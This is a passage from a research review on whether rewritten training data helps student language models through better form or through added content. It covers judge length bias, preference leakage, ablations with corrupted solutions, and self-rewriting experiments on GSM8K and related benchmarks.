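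The length correction can also remove real gains, because a length-controlled score can't distinguish padding from useful elaboration. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the success of longer answers to the additional information they contain. If a student's longer answers win because the added steps help, the regression will assign some of that benefit to length and subtract it.

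*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that when a model's answers are nearly always longer, or nearly always shorter, than the opponent's, the data can't show how the model would do at equal length. Both Alpaca students, the original and the Reflection-Tuning one, write far shorter answers than GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers average 2,049 on the leaderboard's length measure. The length correction would therefore probably raise both students' scores. It raised the original Alpaca 7B from 2.6% to 5.9%, but the 5.9% is an extrapolation to answers five times as long as the ones the model usually writes.

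Length-controlled results for rewritten data are scarce. Reflection-Tuning predates length-controlled scoring, and *Reformatted Alignment* gives raw win rates. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) reports length-controlled results for instruction data built from Dolma, an open text corpus. With 51,200 examples each, student models trained on rewritten answers scored higher than those trained on filtered answers. Rewriting existing answers with a tuned model also worked better than having the same model write answers from scratch.

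The second comparison is more informative because the same model wrote both sets of answers, so any bias the judge has toward that model's style should largely cancel out. The original text therefore seems to have contributed something. However, the paper gives these results little weight because the students' scores were too close for the gaps to mean much. It also notes that length-controlled scores may still favour students trained on GPT-4's outputs.

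### When the judge is related to the rewriter

Students can pick up habits from the model that wrote their training data, and a judge related to that model may rate answers with those habits more highly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this bias preference leakage. They gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B, and trained a separate student on each model's answers. They used pretrained versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B as students to avoid habits from earlier instruction tuning. The three source models then judged the students against each other.

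The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge than when the other student's teacher is. For each student, the calculation takes the win rate given by its own teacher, subtracts the average of the two judges' win rates, and divides the difference by that average. The score is the average of the two students' results. If GPT-4o chose its own student's answers 62% of the time and Gemini chose them 38% of the time, the score would be 24%. A score of zero means the two judges give the same win rates.

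| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both large effects involve Gemini. The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so this pattern could come from a bias in Gemini alone or from a preference that GPT-4o and LLaMA share and Gemini doesn't.

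A test with human labels doesn't have this weakness. The researchers collected comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a student of the GPT-4 family, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. An adjustment based on held-out data reduced this gap to 7.3 points. At least one of the students, Alpaca, is only loosely related to GPT-4, since text-davinci-003 wrote its original training answers.

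Leakage depended strongly on how close the judge was to the teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other recent models from the same two families, and to 2.8% when they were older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). Leakage also rose with the share of the training data that the teacher had written.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers had another model neutralise the style, format or wording of the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the style was neutralised and to 9.8% when the format was. About half of the leakage remained in each case, which could come from other surface features or from shared preferences about what an answer should contain.

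The three main rewriting methods differ in how much they risk leakage, where a judge favors students trained on answers from itself or a related model. The risk is highest for GPT-4 Alpaca, because GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the students. Reflection-Tuning used ChatGPT to write and GPT-4 to judge. These models are less closely matched, so leakage probably explains little of its fifty-point gain. ReAlign used GPT-3.5 for both on AlpacaEval, and its gains of one to four points are so small that leakage could account for all of them.

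*Reformatted Alignment* also reports scores from a second judge, an open-source model called Auto-J. With Auto-J, four of the six students improved, one stayed level, and one got worse: LLaMA-2-13B on Open-Platypus, which had gained 2.5 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Both No Robots students improved with either judge, so their gain seems less likely to depend on the choice of GPT-3.5 as judge.

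*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a recent follow-up, found no evidence that a Claude judge favours students trained on data written by Claude. It trained Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B as dental hygiene coaches on such data, using either 1,000 examples or the full set. If the data creates favouritism, Claude Sonnet 5.5 should be more generous, relative to GPT-6.1 Sol, towards students trained on the full set than towards those trained on 1,000 examples. No metric changed in that direction for both Qwen and Granite. But 1,000 examples may already have produced most of any bias, since the student trained on 926 rewritten examples suggests that a model can pick up a style from very little data. The study also covers only one narrow task.

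Judges also differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a bias towards length in three of the four judges it examined, but not in the fourth, Skywork. A gain that appears with several unrelated judges is therefore much stronger evidence than a gain with one.

### Whether readers want the same thing

A judge's preference for clear form can be reasonable, because a well-organised answer saves readers effort even if it contains nothing new. A student that learns to write that way has improved. But judges may reward form more than readers do.

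*Reformatted Alignment* had both human raters and GPT-4 compare answers from LLaMA-2-13B students trained on original and reformatted data, with instructions that put readability first. The paper reports better readability for all three general datasets, with the largest gain on Open-Platypus (18.7% in GPT-4's judgments). Human raters declared more ties than GPT-4 did, and the researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have stopped at the surface format while people read more carefully. But people may also be readier to call a tie when two answers are close, so the ties alone don't prove that GPT-4 was biased.

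*AALC* (2025) trained models to solve GSM8K and MATH problems in fewer words. When both answers to a problem were correct, people or GPT-4o chose the better one. The shorter answers won more than half the points with both, but the contrast is clearer here because they did better with people than with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's prompt was designed to counter length bias.

Human preference is also a limited measure of correctness. In the comparison by Feuer and colleagues, Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of only 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. Raters can mistake a fluent imitation of a stronger model for a model of equal ability. Human agreement can confirm that readers like a student's new style, but it is weak evidence that the student knows more.

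### Scores that need no judge

Maths benchmarks use a script instead of a judge, but the script still has to find the answer in the student model's output, and it can fail to do so for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

Such effects can be large. Feuer and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned models with different chat templates, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. With one template, a Llama-3-8B student scored 33.3 on LiveBench's data analysis questions and 17.4 on its maths questions. With another, it scored 3.3 and 20.3. A real loss of ability would probably have lowered the maths score too, so the second template more likely led the model to write data analysis answers in a form that the scoring script couldn't match.

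ReAlign's main maths result is probably less vulnerable. The original GSM8K solutions already end with the answer, so both students had learned to put it last, where the script looks for it. This is less certain for the students trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K. MATH answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions, and a student used to writing those may not end a GSM8K solution with the plain number the script needs. The rewritten solutions close with a stated result, so some of the roughly ten-point gain may come from problems that the student trained on the originals also got right but the script marked wrong. This would be easy to check by regrading a few hundred of the rejected outputs by hand.

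## Tests that change the form and hold the content fixed

Even a score that needs no judge can't show why a student model improved. To test whether form was responsible, researchers can change only the form of the training answers, or damage the content and keep the form. If form produces the gain, changing it should change the scores, and damaging the content should hardly affect them. Both tests are hard to do well, because a model asked only to rearrange an answer tends to add text too, and a solution with a wrong result may still consist mostly of correct steps.

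### Explanations without the ReAlign format

The rewritten maths solutions in *Reformatted Alignment* differ from the originals in both layout and explanation. To separate the two, the researchers had the same rewriter, gpt-3.5-turbo, write step-by-step explanations of the original solutions without seeing the ReAlign format. They prompted it to give a reason for each calculation without changing the essence of the answer. They then compared students trained on the original, ReAlign and explained solutions.

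| Training and test set | Version | Average tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Original | 131 | 46.77% | 61.25% |
| GSM8K | Explanations | 342 | 48.60% | 53.37% |
| GSM8K | ReAlign | 328 | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| MATH | Original | 244 | 6.14% | 13.18% |
| MATH | Explanations | 294 | 7.30% | 13.94% |
| MATH | ReAlign | 375 | 7.14% | 15.30% |

On GSM8K, the explanations raised LLaMA-2-13B's score by 1.8 points and ReAlign raised it by 9.9. The explained answers were slightly longer than ReAlign's, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because a score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The explanations lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy, even compared with the lower of its two published baselines (57.62%).

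The pattern is different on MATH, where LLaMA-2-13B did slightly better with explanations than with ReAlign, by about eight problems out of 5,000. The added explanation could therefore account for all of the model's small gain from ReAlign. Mistral-7B gained 0.8 points from explanations and 2.1 from ReAlign.

The researchers conclude that a well-organised format helps more than explanations do. That is plausible for GSM8K, but the explained answers probably had numbered steps too, because the example explanation in the prompt, for the problem about Natalia's clips, was a numbered list. The eight-point difference between the two versions could come from ReAlign's opening analysis, from giving the steps before the reasons, or from a closing result that the scoring script can parse more easily.

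The ablation also lacks a version that uses the ReAlign layout without added explanation, so the 9.9-point gain includes whatever the extra text contributed. A numbered version of the original few lines of arithmetic would have shown the effect of layout alone.

Two further variants of the GSM8K data kept the ReAlign format but each changed one detail. In one, calculations were written separately from the sentences, and in the other, each equation was enclosed in special bracket markers.

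| Version of the GSM8K data | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAlign | 56.63% | 68.16% |
| ReAlign, calculations separate | 55.57% | 62.09% |
| ReAlign, equations in markers | 57.01% | 63.61% |

The paper argues from these scores that formats closer to human habits work better. The LLaMA-2-13B scores don't support this, because all three are within 1.5 points of each other and the version with markers is the highest. The Mistral-7B scores support it only if we use the higher of the two published ReAlign scores. With the lower one, 62.47%, the three versions are again about equal. These formatting details probably mattered little.

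### How few rewritten answers are enough

The researchers varied how many of the original Alpaca answers they replaced with reformatted ones. With 5% reformatted data, LLaMA-2-13B achieved 67% of the improvement in general alignment that the full reformatted set produced. The 5% seems to be a share of the whole dataset, since the full version counts as 29.9%, the proportion of answers that ReAlign changed. If so, about 2,600 reformatted answers produced two-thirds of the improvement that about 15,500 did.

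The paper takes this as a sign that a student model needs only a little data to learn the style and format that expose its knowledge from pretraining. The results with the 926 WizardLM examples in Selective Reflection-Tuning also suggest this.

However, the full set raised the alignment score, an average of four LLM-judged scores on a ten-point scale, only from 5.17 to 5.44. Two-thirds of that gain is 0.18 points, and scores could easily vary by that much between training runs. The student's score on knowledge benchmarks also kept rising as the share of rewritten answers grew, which suggests that the later answers contributed something besides form, perhaps facts from ReAlign's web searches.

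Removing the search step brings the pipeline closer to pure reformatting. Without the search, LLaMA-2-13B's alignment score with the rewritten Open-Platypus data was 6.18, the same as with the original data, compared with 6.24 with the search. These scores aren't precise enough to show that reformatting had no effect, but they don't support the idea that form alone produced the gain on this dataset.

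### Ten examples with damaged content

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, kept the step-by-step form of solutions but damaged their content. They use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step solution and "answer" to mean only the final boxed result. A numbered layout and an added line of reasoning therefore both count as format, so the paper's format effect includes what would otherwise count as elaboration.

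Their main student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained heavily on mathematics. For each benchmark, they chose ten similar training problems and took solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the student's tuned version. They trained the student on these solutions for 20 epochs, then repeated the experiment with damaged solutions. The table shows averages over five benchmarks. Correct solutions raised the average by 26 points, and the last column gives the share of that gain that remained when the solutions were damaged.

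| Ten training examples | MATH500 | GSM8K | Average | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 54.2 | 59.4 | 37.76 | – |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 | 84.2 | 64.04 | 100% |
| Wrong final answers | 79.2 | 88.2 | 62.58 | 94% |
| Steps in disrupted order | 69.8 | 83.6 | 52.36 | 56% |
| Garbled characters | 64.4 | 80.1 | 51.62 | 53% |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 67.6 | 46.74 | 34% |
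| Final answers only | 16.8 | 2.6 | 8.30 | Below untuned |

The top of the table is good evidence that the student already had most of the ability it needed, because ten worked solutions can't teach a model enough mathematics to raise its MATH500 score by 27 points. More data didn't help much in a related experiment with mixed training sets, where the average over four benchmarks was 62.4 with two examples per source, 65.3 with ten, and 64.2 with 2,500. But the model that wrote the solutions scored only 66.8, so there was little more to learn from it.

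The result doesn't depend much on which ten correct solutions the student is given. Five random sets gave MATH500 scores averaging 80.96, with a standard deviation of 0.56. However, the five sets averaged 89.86 on GSM8K, while the score in the table is 84.2 for what should be the same procedure. Differences of a few points, such as the higher GSM8K score with wrong answers, therefore mean little.

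Training on final answers alone severely hurt the student's performance. The student probably learned to answer immediately, without writing out its working. This shows how much a student can gain from working in steps at test time, but it is weak evidence about the effect of layout, because removing the steps also removes the reasoning and nearly all the text.

The solutions with wrong final answers kept almost all of the gain, but much of their content may still be correct, since a solution can set up the problem and do most of the algebra correctly before making a mistake at the end. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers can improve reasoning more than training on correct human-written ones. It notes that many of these model-written solutions contain correct intermediate steps, and that their wording is closer to what the student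 model would write.

The mismatched solutions are the hardest result to explain by format alone. In Yang and colleagues' averages, the student trained on them did worse than the students trained on garbled text or disrupted steps. On MATH500 it scored 48.4, below the untuned model's 54.2. Yang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a student can benefit from mismatched solutions because the reasoning format is intact, and that garbled text and disrupted steps do more noticeable damage.

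The paper describes the mismatched condition both as reasoning steps paired with mismatched solutions and as reasoning that doesn't match the final answer. Either way, the layout was intact, but about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. If the student had needed only the right format, the mismatched examples should have worked almost as well as the correct ones.

Some comparisons with the untuned model are also uncertain. Its CollegeMath score is 21.6 in the table of damaged solutions but 37.5 in another table. If the higher figure is right, garbled solutions (28.2) and disrupted steps (21.8) both made the student worse on that benchmark.

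### The student and the teacher have to suit each other

The same ten-example method worked far less well with most students from other model families. Yang and colleagues trained the students below on solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the last column gives the score of the developer's tuned version of each model.

| Student | Untuned | After ten examples | Developer's tuned version |
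|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 53.0 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.0 | 16.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that weak students can't generalise from so few examples, while the strongest have little left to gain. This fits most of the Qwen models, but it doesn't fit Llama-3.1-70B very well, a large model that gained only 1.7 points and scores 41.1 after tuning. On four of the six benchmarks, DeepSeek-Math-7B had exactly the same score before and after training, so the training may have changed that model very little.

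All the gains above eight points came from Qwen2.5 students. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about ReAlign, because one of ReAlign's students was Mistral-7B, an earlier model. A Qwen model pretrained on maths has already learned a lot of mathematics that ten examples can bring out, and this may not be true of LLaMA-2-13B or Mistral-7B.

Yang and colleagues also varied which model wrote the ten solutions. Every teacher model's solutions had correct answers and the required step-by-step format.

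| Source of the ten solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 34.5 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.3 | 11.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 52.2 | 13.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1 | 8.2 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 32.2 | 12.5 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |

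The choice of teacher changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by up to 27 points, and three of the six teachers made it worse than it was without training. One of the three was DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yang and colleagues attribute its poor result to its long, verbose solutions, and conclude that a teacher's style has to match what the student already tends to write.

The evidence for this match comes almost entirely from one student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Llama-3.1-8B learned least from the tuned version of itself, which should have been the closest match, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored about the same with every teacher. Yang and colleagues also infer the match from the results instead of measuring it beforehand, for example by perplexity. Still, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores show that correct, step-by-step solutions can help or harm the same student depending on how the teacher writes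 them.

### Damaged content and broken logic in long reasoning

Reasoning models write much longer solutions, called long chains of thought, in which they check their work, abandon failed approaches and try again. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested what a student model learns from such text. (This is a different group from the one behind Reflection-Tuning.) They damaged 4,618 correct solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version.

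Some versions changed the content within steps by randomising digits or removing phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again". Others shuffled or deleted steps, or replaced them with steps from solutions to other problems.

| Training data | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 84.8 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 89.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
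| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
| All reflection phrases removed | 86.6 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 79.2 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps taken from other solutions | 77.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

The paper gives the untuned student's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2. Shuffling the steps seems to erase the whole gain if the baseline is 56.7, but leaves about two points of it if the baseline is 54.2. Two of the four tests are also very small (AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40), so a three-point difference in averages could be chance. The larger losses from broken logic also appear on the other two tests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

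Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. But the student could solve almost nothing when all digits were random, which contradicts the claim about content. It might tolerate 70% random digits because the right digit is still the most likely one. If 30% of digits stay as they were and the rest are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so a student can learn the right digit despite the noise. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student can't learn which one is right.

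The wrong-answer test has a different weakness, because its wrong solutions are separate attempts by QwQ rather than altered copies of correct ones. They may contain long stretches of sound reasoning, and they may come from harder problems.

Li and colleagues use "structure" to mean the logical connection between one step and the next. Shuffling the steps of a solution keeps every sentence, but the steps no longer form an argument. Deleting or replacing steps changes the content directly. The results therefore show that a coherent argument matters more than accurate arithmetic in every line, but they provide little evidence about layout.

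The students could copy the style of long reasoning without benefiting from it. After training on data with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reflection phrases 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as many tokens, but averaged only 53.5. A student trained on shuffled steps began over 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Removing reflection phrases from otherwise intact solutions lowered the score by only about three points.

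There is better evidence that the student could already do the reasoning. In a separate test, Li and colleagues sampled up to 128 answers per OlympiadBench problem from untuned students and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. The students needed between 2 and 16 attempts to match their own single-attempt scores after training on 17,000 long solutions. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts and gained very little from the training.

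This is close to the sampling test for telling elaboration from transferred knowledge, but it checks final answers, not individual steps. It suggests that the long solutions mainly made the students more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Prompting gave less consistent results when Yang and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the model's OlympiadBench score from 16.6 to 29.8 but lowered its GSM8K score from 57.7 to 28.1.

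Li and colleagues' results with LoRA also suggest that training was not teaching the model new knowledge. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, yet it worked roughly as well as full training. Earlier research had found that LoRA does much worse than full training when a task requires a model to learn facts.

### Changing the style of the teacher

Other studies have tried to copy or alter the style of a teacher's reasoning. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, identified structural and lexical patterns in successful reasoning and built a synthetic dataset that reproduced them. Students trained on it performed about as well as those trained on the reasoning models' own solutions. Training on synthetic solutions that led to wrong answers also improved performance.

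Lippmann and Yang conclude that distilled reasoning relies significantly on surface patterns. But a synthetic solution that follows these patterns still has to include working for the problem, and may contain plenty of useful reasoning. Students trained on either dataset scored equally, which shows that they didn't need the reasoning models' exact solutions, but they may still have used more than style.

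A cleaner design keeps the teacher the same and changes only how it writes. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) did this in *Antidistillation is Cheap* to stop competitors from training their own models on a company's outputs. They had their teacher, Gemma-3-12B-it, answer 200 questions both normally and in a particular style, and averaged the difference in its internal activations. Adding this average difference to the activations while the model writes pushes its answers towards the style without changing its weights.

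The test used four styles. "Scratchpad" is informal thinking aloud, "jargon" is dense technical language, "distractor" digresses to an unrelated problem, and "dead-end" follows a wrong approach before correcting it. Students trained on a mixture of the four were less accurate than students trained on the teacher's normal answers. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B lost between 9% and a little over 11%, while Qwen3-8B, the strongest student, lost 6% to 7%. The teacher's own accuracy hardly changed.

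On GSM8K, the distractor style lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 32%, even though the teacher was more accurate in this style than in any other. The damage therefore can't be due to a less knowledgeable teacher. The scratchpad style harmed Llama-3.1-8B more than dead ends did, but the reverse was true for the other students.

Two of the four styles also change the content, because digressions add irrelevant text and dead ends add incorrect reasoning. Only scratchpad and jargon come close to changing style alone. Steering a model's activations might also make its individual reasoning steps worse, even if the model still reaches the right answer.

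Ngo and Chattopadhyay then tried to undo the damage by rewriting the answers. A paraphrasing model that swaps words and reorders sentences didn't help, but the students could again learn well from answers rewritten by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Its instructions were to keep every fact, calculation and final answer, preserve the order of the steps, remove irrelevant passages, and use a plain, consistent tone.

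Of these tests, this one probably comes closest to showing a gain from reformatting. If the rewriter followed its instructions, it corrected nothing and added no facts. But removing a digression is more than a change of layout, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay noticed that a strong rewriter can alter the chain of thought. The rewriter also belongs to the same model family as two of the students, so its wording may have been closer to their own. The original answers were deliberately bad, so rewriting them may have helped more than rewriting ordinary human-written data would.

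A student model also doesn't need all its training answers to be in good form. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay steered half of the answers or fewer, students did about as well as with none steered, and they did much worse only when 75% were steered. This agrees with ReAlign's 5% result, in which a small number of well-formatted answers produced most of the improvement.

*TraceForge* (2026) keeps a strong teacher's final answer and generates new reasoning for it in a form native to a particular model family. This design can test whether the style of the reasoning matters when the answer is fixed, although the new reasoning may also contain different steps.

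### From a possible cause to the actual one

Form alone can raise the score of a capable student, at least if form includes working through a problem in steps. This doesn't show that a given rewritten dataset works this way, partly because the baselines differ. Yang and colleagues compare their tuned students with an untuned model, which may not work in steps consistently or put its result where the evaluation expects it. ReAlign's baseline students had already trained on 7,500 GSM8K solutions that show their steps and end with the answer. They had probably learned much of what a model can learn from ten examples, so a 26-point gain over an untuned model is a poor guide to how much of ReAlign's 9.9-point gain came from form.

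The effects of form and content may also overlap. Suppose a student scores 47% with the original answers, 55% with a new layout, 55% with added steps and 57% with both. Either change alone produces eight of the ten points, so a researcher who tested only one would attribute 80% of the gain to it, whichever one it was.

The effects of explanations and format can also depend on each other. ReAlign's GSM8K result for LLaMA-2-13B splits into 1.8 points from explanation and 8.0 from format only if the explanations contribute as much inside the format as outside it. If they become useful only once the layout makes them easy to follow, some of the 8.0 points depend on the explanations too, and a version with the layout alone would gain less than 8.0.

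## Rewriting by the student model itself, and the effect of familiar wording

In most tests of form, a second model still writes the new training text, so some of its knowledge could enter the data along with the new layout. Self-rewriting avoids this because the student restates the human answers itself, and any step it adds is elaboration by definition. If a student trained on its own restatements does better than a copy trained on the original answers, the gain can't come from a stronger model's knowledge.

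Running GPT-4 on the same questions roughly splits the gain. Suppose training on GPT-4's answers beats training on the human ones by ten points, and training on the student's own rewrites beats it by four. Four of the ten points would then be achievable without a stronger model. The cause of the other six would remain unclear, because GPT-4 may have supplied knowledge or may just be better at rewriting a solution without introducing errors.

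### Versions of the same GSM8K answers

Ren, Wu and Liu made this comparison in 2024. Their main student was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, which its developer had already tuned for chat. They trained it on 1,000 GSM8K questions at a time with LoRA, changing only the answers, and tested it on 1,314 problems. A script read the number after the words "Final Answer".

| Training answers | Accuracy | Perplexity | Average tokens |
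|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 41.3% | – | – |
| Human solutions | 43.4% | 4.54 | 129 |
| Human solutions restated by GPT-4 | 47.1% | 4.77 | 157 |
| Human solutions with detail added by GPT-4, human wording kept | 50.6% | 2.59 | 315 |
| Human solutions restated by the student | 51.0% | not given | not given |
| GPT-4, step by step | 57.4% | 2.27 | 283 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 59.7% | 2.35 | 180 |
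| Human solutions restated by Claude 3.5 | 61.4% | 2.90 | 160 |

GPT-4's direct answers beat the human ones by 16.3 points. When GPT-4 added detail to the human solutions but kept their wording, the answers became the longest in the table, but the gain was only 7.2 points. Ren, Wu and Liu conclude that added detail alone doesn't explain the advantage of model-written answers, and that the human style limits the student's performance.

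GPT-4 and Claude each restated the human solutions in their own words, with instructions not to change the logic. Claude's restatements gave the best score of all, 18 points above the originals, with only 31 extra tokens per answer. GPT-4's gave a gain of 3.7 points. Both models can easily solve grade-school problems, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap does match how familiar the wording was to Mistral, as measured by perplexity. Mistral's perplexity was much lower on Claude's restatements than on the human text, and slightly higher on GPT-4's.

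The student's own restatements also beat GPT-4's by 3.9 points. That is hard to explain if the benefit of rewriting comes from the rewriter's ability.

But the result for Claude didn't hold for the other student, Llama-2-13B-chat. That model scored 36.1% with Claude's restatements and 36.4% with the human solutions, even though the restatements also had lower perplexity for it (2.30 against 3.27).

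### Same meaning, different wording

To isolate the effect of familiarity, Ren, Wu and Liu trained separate students on the low- and high-perplexity versions of GPT-4's paraphrased answers, and did the same with Claude's. The table gives Mistral's accuracy, with the perplexity of the training answers in brackets.

| Training answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 43.4% (4.54) | 20.6% (5.83) | 68.0% (51.3) |
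| GPT-4, low perplexity | 60.0% (2.20) | 30.3% (2.10) | 72.2% (6.15) |
| GPT-4, high perplexity | 54.7% (5.58) | 23.1% (4.66) | 70.2% (11.13) |
| Claude, low perplexity | 58.6% (2.36) | 27.7% (2.24) | 71.4% (4.02) |
| Claude, high perplexity | 49.4% (5.96) | 21.8% (8.98) | 70.0% (10.63) |

The low-perplexity version did better in all six of these comparisons and in all six with Llama-2, though once by only a tenth of a point. This is the paper's best evidence that wording matters when meaning stays the same.

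The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of familiar wording. Claude's low-perplexity sets have exactly the same scores and perplexities as its unparaphrased answers, so in practice the test compares originals with paraphrases. The paper describes no check that the paraphrases kept every step. Paraphrasing a worked solution may also make it worse, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

On GSM8K, GPT-4's high-perplexity answers were less familiar to Mistral than the human solutions, yet Mistral scored 11.3 points higher when trained on them. Unfamiliar wording lowered the score by 5.3 points, only about a third of GPT-4's advantage over the human solutions, so something else in GPT-4's answers was helping, most likely their fuller working. On algebra, unfamiliar wording removed 7.2 points of GPT-4's 9.7-point advantage, even though the high-perplexity paraphrases were still more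 familiar to Mistral than the human solutions.

### How much self-rewriting recovers

Ren, Wu and Liu showed Mistral two human solutions, each paired with Mistral's own correct answer to the same problem, as examples of how to rewrite. Mistral then rewrote the human solution to every training question, and a script discarded any rewrite with the wrong final answer. Llama-2 couldn't do the task. In the published example of its failure, it invented rewrites of the example solutions and left out most of the steps.

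The next table adds the dataset of Mistral's own correct answers, from up to five attempts per question, and a version that also includes human answers to the questions Mistral never answered correctly.

| Training answers | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 41.3% | 18.5% | 50.4% |
| Human | 43.4% | 20.6% | 68.0% |
| Student's correct answers only | 44.9% | 25.7% | 58.6% |
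| Student's correct answers, human ones elsewhere | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.8% |
| Human answers rewritten by the student | 51.0% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| Student's answers corrected by GPT-4 | 56.2% | 31.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4's answers | 59.7% | 30.2% | 72.2% |

The share of GPT-4's gain that self-rewriting recovers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{self-rewritten} - \text{human}}{\text{GPT-4} - \text{human}}$$

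On GSM8K this is 7.6 / 16.3, or about 47%. On ECQA it is 1.0 / 4.2, or about 24%.

Neither figure is precise. If we treat the scores as independent and count only the sampling error from the test questions, the 95% range for GSM8K is about 26% to 67%. For ECQA the range runs from below zero to above 100%, because the one-point gain amounts to ten questions. The GSM8K figure is therefore evidence that self-rewriting recovers a substantial part of the gain, but the ECQA figure is too imprecise to show much.

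On algebra, the self-rewritten set did worse than the human one, but it was much smaller because only 24% of Mistral's algebra rewrites passed the filter, against 73.7% on GSM8K and 91.2% on ECQA. When the researchers trained on human solutions to the same 240 or so questions, the model scored 17.4%, compared with 19.6% for the rewrites. The difference is about 17 problems out of 752, which could easily be chance. Mistral's algebra rewrites failed about three-quarters of the time even with the solution in view, which shows that a stronger rewriter is useful for restating hard solutions correctly.

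The filter also makes the 47% hard to interpret. The GSM8K rewrites covered about a quarter fewer questions than the human set, and the questions they did cover were probably the easier ones. Self-rewriting might have recovered more with a full set, but there is no size-matched comparison for GSM8K to test this.

A larger problem is that Mistral was already chat-tuned and scored 41.3% on GSM8K before any of this training. Training on human solutions to 1,000 problems raised its score by only 2.1 points. The solutions may have taught it something while also pulling it away from a way of answering that worked. The results of training on algebra suggest this. Mistral's GSM8K score fell to 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions but rose to 55.3% after training on GPT-4's algebra answers, well above its score after training on human solutions to GSM8K itself.

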